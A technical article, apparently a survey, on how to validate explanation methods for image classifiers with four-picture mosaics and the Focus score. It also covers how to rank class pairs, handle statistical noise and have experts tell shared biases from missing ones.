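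The fall in score from the trained network to the random one is informative because a method that only traced the edges in a picture would score about 0.5 on both. SmoothGrad can't show a fall on cats and dogs because it already scores at chance on the trained network.

The test shows that the map depends on the learned weights, but not that the map is right in every mosaic. A method could pass while regularly missing one kind of evidence, as Grad-CAM did with the bench classifier's park bias.

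### Do the rankings agree?

Fresz and colleagues asked whether the scores are a reliable way to choose a method. They added SHAP and the built-in maps of B-cos networks to the original six methods. SHAP estimates each superpixel's average contribution across many combinations of visible superpixels. The classifiers were ResNet-50 and VGG11.

They used three sets of mosaics. The first combined images of tabby cats and sports cars, two ImageNet classes that look nothing alike. The second combined images of the two similar breeds of mountain dog. These two sets each had 100 mosaics per class. The third was the original set of 10,000 mosaics from all ImageNet classes.

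To measure agreement, they treated each mosaic as a judge who ranks the explanation methods by Focus score. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among judges with the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 if all mosaics give the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. These are the values for all eight methods:

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
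| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two mountain dogs | 0.25 | 0.14 |

With ResNet-50 and dissimilar classes, a modest number of mosaics is therefore enough to identify the best-scoring method. The ranking is less stable with VGG11, perhaps partly because VGG11 classifies mosaics poorly. For the cat-and-car mosaics, ResNet-50's top five predictions included each class about three-quarters of the time, compared with a little over half the time for VGG11.

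The highest-scoring method also varied by network. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the highest mean Focus score for ResNet-50 but only the fifth-highest for VGG11, where Grad-CAM ranked first. After also considering negative relevance, Fresz and colleagues recommended LRP and SHAP for ImageNet, with reservations about both.

The measures that use negative relevance mostly gave more stable rankings than the Focus score. On the mountain dogs with ResNet-50, alpha for recall was 0.98, against 0.24 for the Focus score of the same four methods. But a ranking can be stable for a trivial reason. The recall of B-cos maps, for example, is close to 1 for nearly every picture, so its consistency across mosaics reflects a general property of the method rather than its faithfulness.

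Fresz and colleagues also checked whether different methods give low scores to the same mosaics, which matters more for finding biases. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the mosaics in the same order. For the cat-and-car mosaics and ResNet-50, the highest correlation between any two methods was 0.54. Most were near zero, and some were negative. The mosaics that score lowest with Grad-CAM would therefore mostly differ from those that score lowest with SmoothGrad.

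On the mountain dogs, some correlations were much higher, and the one between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ was close to 1. Fresz and colleagues suggest that some methods fail together on such pairs. The agreement could also be a good sign, because if a classifier really uses the same features for both dogs, faithful methods should agree on where those features are. The evidence for this is weak, since Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are nearly the same method.

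Noise may explain part of the disagreement on the easy pair. On VGG19, Rao and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the grid scores of Grad-CAM and integrated gradients rose from 0.3 to 0.78 after they blurred the integrated-gradients maps.

### Does the network mix the pictures?

All of these comparisons count relevance on an outer image as a mistake, but it may be correct, because the network scores the mosaic as a whole. For example, the two dogs supported each other's class.

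Rao and colleagues answer the objection with a control that makes mixing impossible. They pass each picture through the convolutional layers separately and give each quadrant its own classifier head, a copy of the network's final part, which turns features into class scores. The head for the top-left quadrant receives features only from the top-left picture. If an explanation of that head's output assigns relevance to any other quadrant, the explanation method is certainly wrong.

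Another test places two pictures of the same class in opposite corners, with the classifier's head connected to only one of them. A method that follows the classifier should mark only the connected picture, while a method that highlights anything typical of the class will mark both.

Grad-CAM marked both because step 3 of its calculation averages the gradients over the whole grid, which gives a feature map the same weight in connected and disconnected quadrants. Integrated gradients was almost perfect, since the gradient in a disconnected quadrant is exactly zero. Methods that produce noisy maps can therefore pass this control even though well-known methods with tidy maps fail it.

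The error affects Grad-CAM less in an ordinary mosaic, because both target images contribute to the score. It has no effect at the last layer of ResNet-18, where the gradients are equal at every position. But the result is a reason for caution with networks that treat positions differently, including VGG16.

Rao and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which each quadrant has its own head but the convolutional filters can still reach across the seams. The results were very similar, which suggests that most of the mixing happens when the network pools the features of all four pictures rather than at the seams.

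The control doesn't test whether relevance is in the right place within a quadrant, so passing it is a minimum requirement. It also can't reveal shared biases, because an outer image that can't affect the target's score can't provide false evidence for it. It makes sense to test the explanation method with separate heads first, then return to ordinary mosaics to look for shared biases.

### Vision transformers and newer methods

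The networks in these studies are convolutional, and most date from 2012 to 2016. There are few grid tests on vision transformers. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 include such tests, but both used four pictures of different classes instead of the standard mosaic with two target images.

In the larger of the two, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, tested several methods on 500 grids and four transformers of similar design that differ mainly in their training. Three of the methods are specific to transformers:

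- AttnLRP extends LRP with rules for attention. It divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the information they multiply.
- Chefer-LRP weights each layer's attention maps by their gradients and combines them across layers.
- LeGrad adds up the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention maps, layer by layer.

DAVE, the study's own method, uses only part of a transformer layer's gradient. It keeps the transformation that the layer applied to the input and drops the part that describes how that transformation would change if the input changed. It then averages the result over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the input and multiplies by the pixel values. The table shows the mean share of positive relevance that falls in the correct picture, which would be 0.25 by chance.

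| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| LeGrad | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Chefer-LRP | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DAVE | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Even the best method left at least a third of the positive relevance in the wrong pictures. This may be partly due to the grids, because the transformers took inputs of 224 by 224 pixels and each picture apparently had only half its usual width. The B-cos transformers in the same study did much better, with built-in maps that scored 0.80 and 0.88. But they are different networks, so they don't help someone who has to examine an existing classifier.

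The other study, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025), added noise to the input and counted only pixels that reliably stayed among the most relevant. It tested twelve methods across four convolutional networks and one transformer, ViT-B/16, but did not test LRP on the transformer. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks weighted by the class score, had the best balance of stability and correct placement on the transformer.

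Rao and colleagues had found that RISE performed poorly on convolutional networks. Their result probably differs from that of Anani and colleagues because the two studies scored the maps differently. RISE gives every pixel some positive relevance, so the share of total relevance in the right picture moves towards chance even if the peaks are there. Anani and colleagues counted only the peaks. RISE is therefore a poor match for the Focus score, though it may still be useful for looking at individual mosaics.

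Tests without grids also suggest that results from convolutional networks don't carry over to other architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) ranked methods on eight networks by how often the most relevant pixel lay inside a box around the object. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was only 0.35. Grad-CAM's most relevant pixel was inside the box in 98% of pictures on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B/16, but in only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose attention takes less computation. A random point would have been inside the box 61% of the time. This test measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, so its results are only a reason to run one's own test.

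*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar test with all maps reduced to the same resolution. AttnLRP and a version of LRP with the γ setting performed best on ViT-B/16, which is consistent with the grid results for AttnLRP on the same kind of network.

Grad-CAM also needs a different layer in a standard transformer. The final classifier often uses only one summary token, so the tokens that represent parts of the image receive no gradient at the last layer and the map would be empty. Nishankar and colleagues therefore took the features from the start of the last block.

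### A rule for choosing

The safest rule is to choose the method using class pairs that look nothing alike before applying it to the suspicious pairs. Choosing the method that scores highest on the suspicious pairs would favor methods that miss evidence shared between classes, which is what the search is meant to find.

For a convolutional network that averages its features at the end, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer is the first candidate and LRP with an emphasis on positive contributions the second. For a transformer, the candidates are AttnLRP, Chefer-LRP and DAVE. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, compared methods on eight datasets and found that results on one need not hold on another, so each candidate has to prove itself on the classifier and pictures in question. It should meet three conditions:

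1. Its mean Focus score on the easy pairs is well above 0.5, whichever of the two classes is the target.
2. The mean falls to about 0.5 when the classifier's last layer receives random weights.
3. On ordinary pictures, removing the most relevant pixels lowers the class score much more than removing the least relevant ones.

The test for the third condition must be chosen carefully. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) ran several tests on a useless map with the value 0.5 at almost every pixel. The map scored about as well as real explanations on Average Drop, a common test that dims the picture according to the map. It scored poorly on ROAD, which compares the two orders of removal and blends removed pixels into their surroundings.

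If several methods meet the conditions, the one with the smallest spread on easy pairs is best for ranking mosaics. A second method that works differently is useful for checking the mosaics at the bottom of the list.

Some signs of a wrong choice appear only once the search is under way:

- Almost every class pair scores about 0.5, although the classifier is accurate and recognizes the classes in the mosaics.
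- The map barely changes when the target class changes.
- Relevance gathers in the same place in every mosaic, such as a corner or a seam.
- The lowest-scoring mosaics have a layout in common and not a pair of classes or a visible pattern.
- Two classes that the classifier often confuses score close to 1. The method is probably missing evidence that they share.
- The second method puts the relevance somewhere else in most of the low-scoring mosaics. Until a test on the classifier itself settles the matter, those mosaics are weak evidence of a bias.

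## Selecting class pairs and high- and low-scoring mosaics

Once an explanation method has passed its checks, it can score far more mosaics than anyone could look at. The selection step ranks pairs of classes, then picks a few dozen mosaics from the chosen pairs for a domain expert to review.

### Two-class mosaics and pair ranking

A two-class mosaic contains two images of the target class and two of a single outer class. Each ordered pair (target, outer) has an average Focus score, taken over many such mosaics. The pairs with the lowest averages are the main candidates for a shared bias, and the reviewer receives the highest- and lowest-scoring mosaics from each.

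In their worked example with museum artworks, however, Arias-Duart and colleagues reused the mosaics from their comparison of explanation methods. The outer images in these mosaics could come from any class other than the target. They averaged the scores for each target class and chose polychromed wood, which had the lowest average. They then found that oil on canvas was the outer class associated with the lowest scores. It appeared in 8 of the 100 mosaics for polychromed wood, about as many as expected when 200 outer images come from 28 classes. The art experts reviewed all eight.

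The cause of a low score is harder to identify when a mosaic contains more than two classes. If an oil painting shares a mosaic with a picture from a third class, either picture may have drawn the relevance. Limiting each mosaic to two classes makes it clear which class drew it.

Choosing the target class first can also hide the worst pair. Suppose a target class scores 0.92 against 27 outer classes and 0.60 against one. Its average is 0.91, so a class that scores 0.88 against every outer class would be chosen before it, even though that class has no unusual pair. Ranking all the pairs avoids this. Arias-Duart and colleagues picked one class for illustration and expected a real application to cover all target classes, or the ones of interest.

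In 2023, Arias-Duart and colleagues described other grids, including one-by-two mosaics with a single image from each class, which make it easy to trace a score to a picture. They also proposed using more images per class to give a bias more chances to appear, and combining three images of one class with one of another to see whether the classifier has learned one class better. In that last design, the chance level is 0.75 when the class with three images is the target and 0.25 when the other class is, instead of the usual 0.5.

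### Why the order of the pair matters

A shared bias usually runs in one direction. A classifier that recognises benches by vegetation may find evidence for "bench" in pictures of mugs on lawns, while nothing in its bench pictures looks like a mug. Suppose that in mosaics of these two classes, the map for "bench" puts 80 units of relevance on the benches and 50 on the mugs, and the map for "mug" puts 90 on the mugs and 5 on the benches. The pair (bench, mug) then scores 0.62, and (mug, bench) scores 0.95. Their average, 0.78, understates the bias and does not show its direction.

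The same mosaics work for both orders of a class pair, since a mosaic of two benches and two mugs is valid with either class as the target. Only the attribution map has to be computed twice.

### Choosing the mosaics within a pair

The lowest-scoring mosaics are hard to interpret alone because anything their outer images have in common could be the cause of the low scores. If the oil paintings in these mosaics all show people in dark rooms, the classifier may be responding to the people or to the darkness. The highest-scoring mosaics can help separate these explanations. If their oil paintings are dark landscapes without people, darkness becomes a less likely explanation. The comparison works best when both groups come from the same ordered pair, so that only the images differ.

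Some precautions make the comparison fairer. They are suggestions, not part of the published procedure:

- Use each of the six layouts equally often within a pair, since the position of the target images affects the score.
- Allow each picture only once in the selection. Otherwise a single odd painting can fill the bottom of the list.
- To catch missing biases, add mosaics in which one target image has much less relevance than the other, whatever their Focus score.

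The selection also depends on the explanation method, because different methods often give low scores to different mosaics.

### How many pairs there are

K classes give K × (K − 1) ordered pairs. The 29 classes of artworks give 812, which is manageable. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet give 999,000, and ten mosaics per pair would total almost ten million. Fresz and colleagues had the hardware and time for only 10,000.

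One could shorten the list of class pairs by using the classifier's confusions, though Arias-Duart and colleagues did not try this. For each target class, one could average the probability that the classifier gives it on the test images of each other class, and keep the five outer classes with the highest averages. That leaves 5,000 ordered pairs, half a percent of the total. Probabilities are more useful here than counts of wrong answers because they also reflect evidence that was too weak to change the answer.

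This kind of shortlist favours classes that look alike, such as the two mountain dogs, for which a low score is unsurprising. It will also miss a shared bias if the cue seldom appears in the outer class. For example, if only one mug in fifty stands on a lawn, the average probability of "bench" over all mugs stays low. It would be sensible to add some random pairs and some that a domain expert considers suspicious.

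For some networks, a faster screen could cover every pair. At the last layer of ResNet-18, Grad-CAM's weights don't depend on position, so a picture's positive relevance for a class in a mosaic should be roughly proportional to its positive relevance when the picture is alone. One could run each test picture through the network once, compute its relevance for all 1,000 classes, and obtain approximate Focus scores by addition and division. Features near the seams of a mosaic also depend on the neighbouring pictures, so the lowest-scoring pairs would still need to be checked with real mosaics.

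### Why a low average may be chance

A few mosaics can have a low average score just because of which images were drawn. Fresz and colleagues warn that randomly chosen images may be unusually easy or difficult to distinguish, and recommend repeating the experiment or building more mosaics.

The standard error measures how far the average score of n mosaics typically lies from the average of an unlimited number. It equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. For ResNet-18 and Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Arias-Duart and colleagues reported a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.085. With ten mosaics, the standard error is 0.085/√10, or 0.027, so a class pair with a true mean of 0.88 could average 0.83.

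The problem gets worse when one picks the lowest of many averages. The last column of this table shows the lowest average to expect if all 999,000 pairs had the same true mean of 0.88 and their averages differed only by chance.

| Mosaics per pair | Standard error | Range of about 95% of averages | Lowest of 999,000 averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.017 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.80 |
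| 100 | 0.008 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.84 |

With ten mosaics per pair, about 23,000 pairs would average more than two standard errors below the mean even without any bias. This assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution. Scores cannot exceed 1 but can fall far below it, so the lowest averages may be lower than under a normal distribution. The standard deviation also comes from mosaics with mixed outer classes, so the scores for a particular pair may vary more or less.

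The eight mosaics in the artwork example were few by this standard. The standard deviation for that collection was 0.094, so the standard error with eight mosaics was 0.033. Even if all 28 outer classes were equally good, the lowest would score about 0.07 below the mean on average by chance. The experts did find a pattern in the eight mosaics, but the ranking alone was weak evidence that oil on canvas differed from the other classes.

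A practical remedy is to score all the candidate pairs with a few mosaics, then score the lowest few hundred again with new ones. Pairs that scored low by chance will tend to move back towards the mean. The second average should exclude the first round's mosaics, since they were used to select the pairs.

More mosaics help only if they contain new pictures. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, enough for 25 mosaics that use each target picture once. Further mosaics reuse pictures, so the formula understates the uncertainty of the average.

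In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) offer a way to handle this error. They divide pictures of the same class into groups by clustering the network's last features, then build 25 mosaics for each pair of groups. For each pair, they calculate the share of positive relevance for that class that falls on one group. They then use a t-test to check whether the average share differs from 0.5, the value expected if both groups provide equally strong evidence for the class to the classifier.

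The test should compare a class pair's average score with the target class's average against all other classes, rather than with the chance level of 0.5. A pair that averages 0.70 is far above chance, but it is suspicious if the target class averages 0.90 against the others. The test should also require stronger evidence when there are many pairs, because at the customary 5% threshold, 5,000 unbiased pairs would produce about 250 false alarms.

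The design of Santos and colleagues also finds missing biases that ordinary mosaics tend to overlook. Their classifier found stronger evidence for "baby" in babies seen from the front than from the side, and for "train" in colourful trains seen from the side than in dark ones seen from the front. The groups with the weakest evidence tended to have few similar pictures in the training data. Exceptions included the airplane class of one collection, where one group contained only three pictures and the groups barely differed.

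### A test with a planted bias

Researchers have deliberately biased a classifier to check that the Focus score changes in response. They trained it only on cats indoors and dogs outdoors, and confirmed that it had learned to distinguish the settings instead of the animals. The Focus score fell when the mosaics contained this bias.

How large a fall to expect depends on which pictures the mosaic combines. The table below gives the expected scores for an extreme version of this classifier, which treats every indoor scene as evidence for "cat" and ignores the animals.

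| Target images | Outer images | Expected Focus score |
|---|---|---|
| Cats indoors | Dogs outdoors | Near 1 |
| Cats indoors | Dogs indoors | About 0.5 |
| Cats outdoors | Dogs indoors | Near 0 |
| Cats outdoors | Dogs outdoors | Unstable, as there is hardly any evidence for "cat" |

The experiment supports using low scores as a sign of bias, at least when the bias is strong. It was easier than most searches because the researchers knew which settings to compare and the training pictures contained no exceptions. If a classifier used both the animal and the room, its score would fall less. If the test pictures had followed the same rule as the training pictures, the researchers could have made only the mosaics in the table's first row, and the scores would not have revealed the bias.

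### Backgrounds found in only one class

The first row shows the main kind of bias that mosaic scores miss, such as when benches appear only in parks. Fresz and colleagues point out that when only one class has a certain background, the scores are high, although a person looking at the maps would notice a bias.

The blind spot occurs under the same conditions that make a classifier likely to learn a background. In 2023, Arias-Duart and colleagues trained a small network on objects in their typical settings. It classified 100% of similar test pictures correctly, but only 65% after they replaced the backgrounds with white. Mosaics made from the original test pictures could still have scored very well.

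Pair ranking makes this worse. A class with an exclusive background has a high average Focus score against every outer class, so none of its pairs reaches the shortlist and reviewers never see its maps. Besides the highest-scoring mosaics from the lowest-scoring pairs, the selection therefore needs some mosaics from the highest-scoring pairs, ideally at least a few for every target class. In these, the reviewer has to look at where the relevance lies within the target images, which the Focus score doesn't measure.

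Changing the background can reveal such a bias without a map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares a classifier's accuracy on two edited versions of a set of pictures. In one, each object has a new background from its own class, and in the other the background comes from a random class. Both versions contain traces of editing, so the difference in accuracy mainly reflects the information in the background. If a classifier scores 90% on the first version and 75% on the second, its background focus is 0.15 and its object focus is 0.85. These values describe the whole classifier, but one could calculate the difference for each class and review the classes with the largest values. The method requires cut-out objects and does not identify which part of the background matters.

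### Clustering attribution maps

SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis) is a method for finding unusual strategies that a classifier uses within one class. It computes an LRP map for each picture and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, which links each map to those most like it and then finds groups with few links between them. A person then studies the groups instead of every map. If most maps for "horse" highlight the animal but one group highlights a corner of the picture, that group is worth examining.

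*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), the study that introduced SpRAy, examined an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of a picture. The classifier recognised some horses by a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. Averages of its maps showed that the problem was general, with relevance for "horse" gathered along the bottom of the picture and in the corner with the watermark, and relevance for "boat" at the bottom. A neural network trained for the same task had its relevance near the centre, where the objects usually were.

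Mosaics would probably have missed the watermark, because relevance on it counts as correctly placed as long as it appears only on horse pictures. SpRAy does not need a second class to contain the cue, so it can find some of the biases that mosaics miss. But SpRAy looks for differences between maps, and if the classifier uses a background in every picture of a class, the maps may form one large group with nothing to compare it with.

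SpRAy also has trouble with cues whose position varies between images. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that it groups maps mainly by the position of the relevance. A watermark that appears in different corners would probably form a separate group for each corner. The human figures in oil paintings could cause the same difficulty, since they may stand anywhere. A Focus score does not depend on position within a quadrant, and a low score also shows which outer class contains the misleading evidence. A researcher could use both methods by applying SpRAy to the target classes that score high on mosaics. Researchers can also use SpRAy's groups as labels when they correct a classifier.

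### Adding up relevance over named regions

Hinns and Martens propose segment attribution tables as a way to find cues whose position varies from picture to picture. A segmentation model divides each picture into named parts, such as "eyes", "mane" and "watermark". They rank the parts by average relevance per pixel, with 1 for the highest, then average the ranks over many pictures to show which parts matter to the classifier in general.

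To test the method, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They then measured the watermark's average rank among twelve parts, using test pictures that all had the watermark. When 10% of the zebras in the training data had it, its average rank was 9.7, last of the twelve. At 15% its average rank was 5.0, second to the eyes. At 25% it was 2.3, first of the twelve, but accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the watermark was visible in the table well before a comparison of accuracy would have raised much concern.

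The experiment shows that the method can measure a cue once somebody has named it. Hinns and Martens added "watermark" to the list of parts themselves, and edited suggestions from ChatGPT for the other parts. The segmentation model can also divide images into parts without a list, but a cue that it fails to separate from its surroundings will not get its own row. Mosaics don't need a list and can reveal a pattern that nobody has named, if it also occurs in another class.

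Another of their tests is closer to the problem of exclusive backgrounds. They used a collection of action pictures whose training set links each action to a setting, such as climbing to rock walls and diving to water. They compared a network trained on these pictures with one whose training data included some pictures from other settings. For the three actions they examined, the person had more influence in the second network, while settings such as rock and water generally had less. The settings still had some influence, and the person still ranked low for diving and fishing. Someone with only the first network would have seen its reliance on rock and water without pictures of people climbing elsewhere.

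### Comparing maps with masks and with each other

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, compare an attribution map with a mask that outlines the object. First they divide both by their sums, so that each adds up to 1. If m and q are the resulting values at the same position, the score is

Σ mq / Σ ((m + q)/2)²,

where both sums run over all positions. It is 1 if the map and mask are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. The value is not a percentage of relevance on the object. For example, take a picture with two positions and an object that fills one of them. A map with half its relevance on each position scores 0.5/0.625, or 0.80.

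Serianni and colleagues tested the score on Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds over water and land. The average score for the bird mask was 0.72 when half of the training birds appeared over their usual background, and 0.42 when all of them did. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The mask score therefore fell by 42% and the accuracy by 74%, which does not support their statement that the two declines match almost exactly in proportion. The score does move in the right direction, including when each background appears with only one kind of bird, which is when mosaics made from similar pictures would fail.

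Serianni and colleagues also use the formula to compare a classifier's maps for two labels in the same picture. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the maps for "wearing lipstick" and "male" nearly coincided, with a score of 0.94. The lipstick map covered the mouth, eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair, which suggests that the classifier was using gender as a cue. "Blond hair" and "wavy hair" had similar statistical links to "male", but their scores were 0.72 and 0.65. Changing the link in the training data altered the score for wavy hair but barely affected the score for blond hair. Serianni and colleagues suspect that an unlabelled characteristic connects blond hair with gender.

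Overlap does not prove that a classifier uses the same evidence for two labels. "Eyeglasses" and "male" had an overlap score of 0.86, although their statistical link was weak. Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks to predict "male" from portraits with and without glasses. The network trained on portraits with glasses focused mainly on the mouth. They concluded that the original classifier had used different features in the same place for the two labels. Mosaics avoid this confusion because the target and outer images occupy separate quadrants, so the map can show evidence for one class in a picture of another. But it still cannot show whether the classifier used the colour, shape or texture of a highlighted region.

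Any faults in the maps also affect these region scores. In experiments with planted biases, *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found that attribution maps detected the biases but could mislead. In one case, most of the relevance was where it was expected, but a test that alters the most relevant pixels did not confirm that the classifier had used them. The paper advises against relying on visual inspection or a single measure.

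### Letting an AI agent propose the cases

An AI agent can search for biases without an attribution map. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), the agent writes several hypotheses about a classifier, tests them with experiments and revises them after each result. It reports a bias only when repeated experiments support it. The examples in its instructions include a dog classifier that prefers white dogs.

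Maps are poorly suited to that example because they may highlight the dog whether it is white or brown, and a mosaic of dogs and cats would score high in either case. An agent can vary the colour and compare the scores. However, it can test only the hypotheses it generates, whereas a low-scoring pair of classes can draw attention to a pattern that no agent or person had proposed testing.

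## How reviewers tell shared bias from missing bias

A low Focus score marks a mosaic as unusual but doesn't show which error caused the low score. A reviewer has to work that out from the attribution map and the pictures. Arias-Duart and colleagues published three examples of this.

### Three published cases

In the first case, the target class was "peacock" and the outer class was "common iguana", both from ImageNet. One mosaic scored 0.82 and another 0.49. The low-scoring mosaic showed a shared bias, because relevance for "peacock" fell on the iguana's cheek shield, a large round scale that resembles the eyespot on a peacock's feather.

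The scores fit this reading. Suppose each peacock in the high-scoring mosaic had 41 units of relevance and the two iguanas had 18 between them. If one peacock lost all its relevance, the score would fall only to 0.69. To reach 0.49 with the peacocks unchanged, the iguanas would need about 85 units, more than both peacocks together. Otherwise, both peacocks would have to lose about four-fifths of their relevance. This is a rough check because the two mosaics contain different pictures.

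The second case came from the indoor scenes collection, with "classroom" as the target class and "kindergarten" as the outer class. One mosaic scored 0.85 and another 0.60. In the lower-scoring mosaic, a classroom without tables received little relevance, which makes this a missing bias.

In the third case, polychromed wood against oil on canvas, two art experts, Gema Campo-Francés and Nina Viladrich, named human figures as the cue. They had helped to create the collection of artworks, so they knew the pictures well. Arias-Duart and colleagues reported a single joint answer from the experts, who had no high-scoring mosaics from the same pair for comparison. The answer is plausible, but it rests on only eight mosaics.

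### Five questions for each mosaic

These cases suggest a sequence of questions, though Arias-Duart and colleagues did not present them as a checklist. Most of the practical details below are suggestions.

1. Which quadrant gained or lost relevance?
2. What visible pattern fits the change?
3. Does the pattern recur in other mosaics?
4. Is the pattern legitimate evidence for the class?
5. What else could explain the change?

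To answer the first question, reviewers need to know how much relevance is normal. They can calculate the median relevance of the target images and of the outer images over all mosaics of a class pair, then compare each quadrant with the relevant median. Judging by colour alone is risky because programs usually scale the colours to the largest value in the map. A classroom image with 20 units of relevance looks almost empty beside one with 200, even if 20 is normal for classrooms.

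The second question requires a different approach for each error. For a shared bias, the map highlights the evidence, and the reviewer can compare that part of the outer image with the highlighted parts of the target images. A missing bias is caused by something the image lacks, so the map can't highlight it. The reviewer has to find what this image lacks by comparing it with target images that did draw relevance. The explanation about tables would be stronger if the relevance in other classrooms fell mainly on their tables.

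It helps to describe the pattern in visual terms before interpreting it, because "a round patch with a dark rim" leaves more possibilities open than "an eyespot". The description also shouldn't be more precise than the map. Each value in a Grad-CAM map of ResNet-18 covers a square 32 pixels wide, which on a small iguana could include the cheek shield, the eye and part of the neck.

To answer the third question, the reviewer can make predictions about new mosaics. Suppose the reviewer suspects that human figures count as evidence for polychromed wood. Someone prepares 20 new mosaics, each with one oil painting that contains people and one that doesn't. Before seeing any maps, the reviewer predicts that the painting with people will receive more relevance. If figures made no difference, each prediction would have a 50% chance of being right, and the reviewer would get 16 or more right only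 about 0.6% of the time. That many correct predictions would be much stronger evidence than finding people in the mosaics that suggested the idea.

Reviewers need knowledge of the subject to answer the fourth question, and the answer may differ for the cue and for the way the classifier uses it. Eyespots are excellent evidence for a peacock, but the classifier mistakenly accepts things that only resemble eyespots. Tables are reasonable evidence for a classroom, but some classrooms have no tables, and kindergartens have them too.

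For the fifth question, a prepared list keeps the reviewer from stopping at the first plausible idea. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* includes such a list in its AI agent's instructions, covering settings, demographic differences, and technical causes such as lighting, angle, scale and image quality. For mosaics, the list should also include a wrong label, a second object in the picture, relevance that spilled across a seam, and an unfavourable layout. The table applies the questions to the published cases, and the alternatives in its last column are suggestions.

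| Target and outer class | What changed | Visible pattern | Legitimate evidence? | Alternatives to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacock, common iguana | An iguana gained relevance | Round cheek shield | Eyespots are, cheek shields are not | The iguana's eye, the texture of its scales |
| Classroom, kindergarten | A classroom had little relevance | No tables | Tables help but are not essential | Unusual camera angle, few pupils, wrong label |
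| Polychromed wood, oil on canvas | Oil paintings gained relevance | Human figures | Weak, since both classes contain them | Faces alone, religious subjects, dark backgrounds |

A reviewer can answer all five questions and still be wrong about the cause, because the evidence so far is a correlation between pictures and maps. Changing the suspected pattern in a picture tests the cause more directly.

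### When one mosaic contains both errors

A single mosaic can contain both a shared bias and a missing bias. In an invented example, the classifier that recognises benches partly by vegetation assigns 40 units of relevance for "bench" to an ordinary bench and 8 to an ordinary mug, so an ordinary mosaic scores 80/96, or 0.83.

| Mosaic | Bench 1 | Bench 2 | Mug 1 | Mug 2 | Focus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
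| Bench in a park, bench in a bare room, mug on a lawn, mug on a desk | 40 | 4 | 36 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The same with an ordinary mug instead of the mug on a lawn | 40 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0.73 |
| The same with an ordinary bench instead of the bench in a bare room | 40 | 40 | 36 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Both replacements | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 0.83 |

Neither replacement alone restores the score, so the mosaic contains two errors. A reviewer who stopped after noticing the bright patch on the lawn would report only the shared bias. This mistake is easy to make because a bright patch is more noticeable than an empty quadrant.

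The classroom mosaic may be a real example. If two classrooms contribute equally to a score of 0.85 and one loses all its relevance, the score falls to 0.74. The low-scoring mosaic got 0.60, so the classroom without tables probably doesn't account for the whole fall. The kindergartens may have received more relevance than usual, perhaps because of their own tables. The other classroom may also have been weaker than those in the first mosaic. The four sums would show which of these happened.

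When both errors occur, the reviewer should record them separately and then ask whether one cue could explain both, as vegetation could here. If so, the two errors together make the suspicion more credible than either would alone.

### When maps help people predict a classifier

The procedure assumes that people can learn something true about a classifier from its maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps, 47 of which compared people who saw maps with people who didn't. Maps improved performance on at least one comparison in 55% of these 47, made no difference in 70% and reduced performance in 30%. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study could have several outcomes.

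Benefits were more common when people judged the classifier than when they judged the picture, which is encouraging for mosaics. In tasks about the classifier, the benefits usually appeared only for pictures it got wrong, which is another reason to keep misclassified pictures in the mosaics. But few of the studies resemble an expert review. Only three of the 68 asked people whether a classifier relied on an artefact, and fewer than 9% used experts on the subject of the pictures.

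Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's answers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Each person went through three rounds of seeing five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicting its answers for seven new pictures without maps. One group saw no maps in either part. Another saw a control map that highlighted conspicuous parts of the picture without using the classifier. Six other groups each saw maps from a different explanation method.

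The tasks were:

- Detecting a bias. The classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the answers shown were wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognising the animals.
- Learning an unfamiliar strategy. The classifier distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which most people cannot do.
- Understanding failures. A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the answers shown were wrong.

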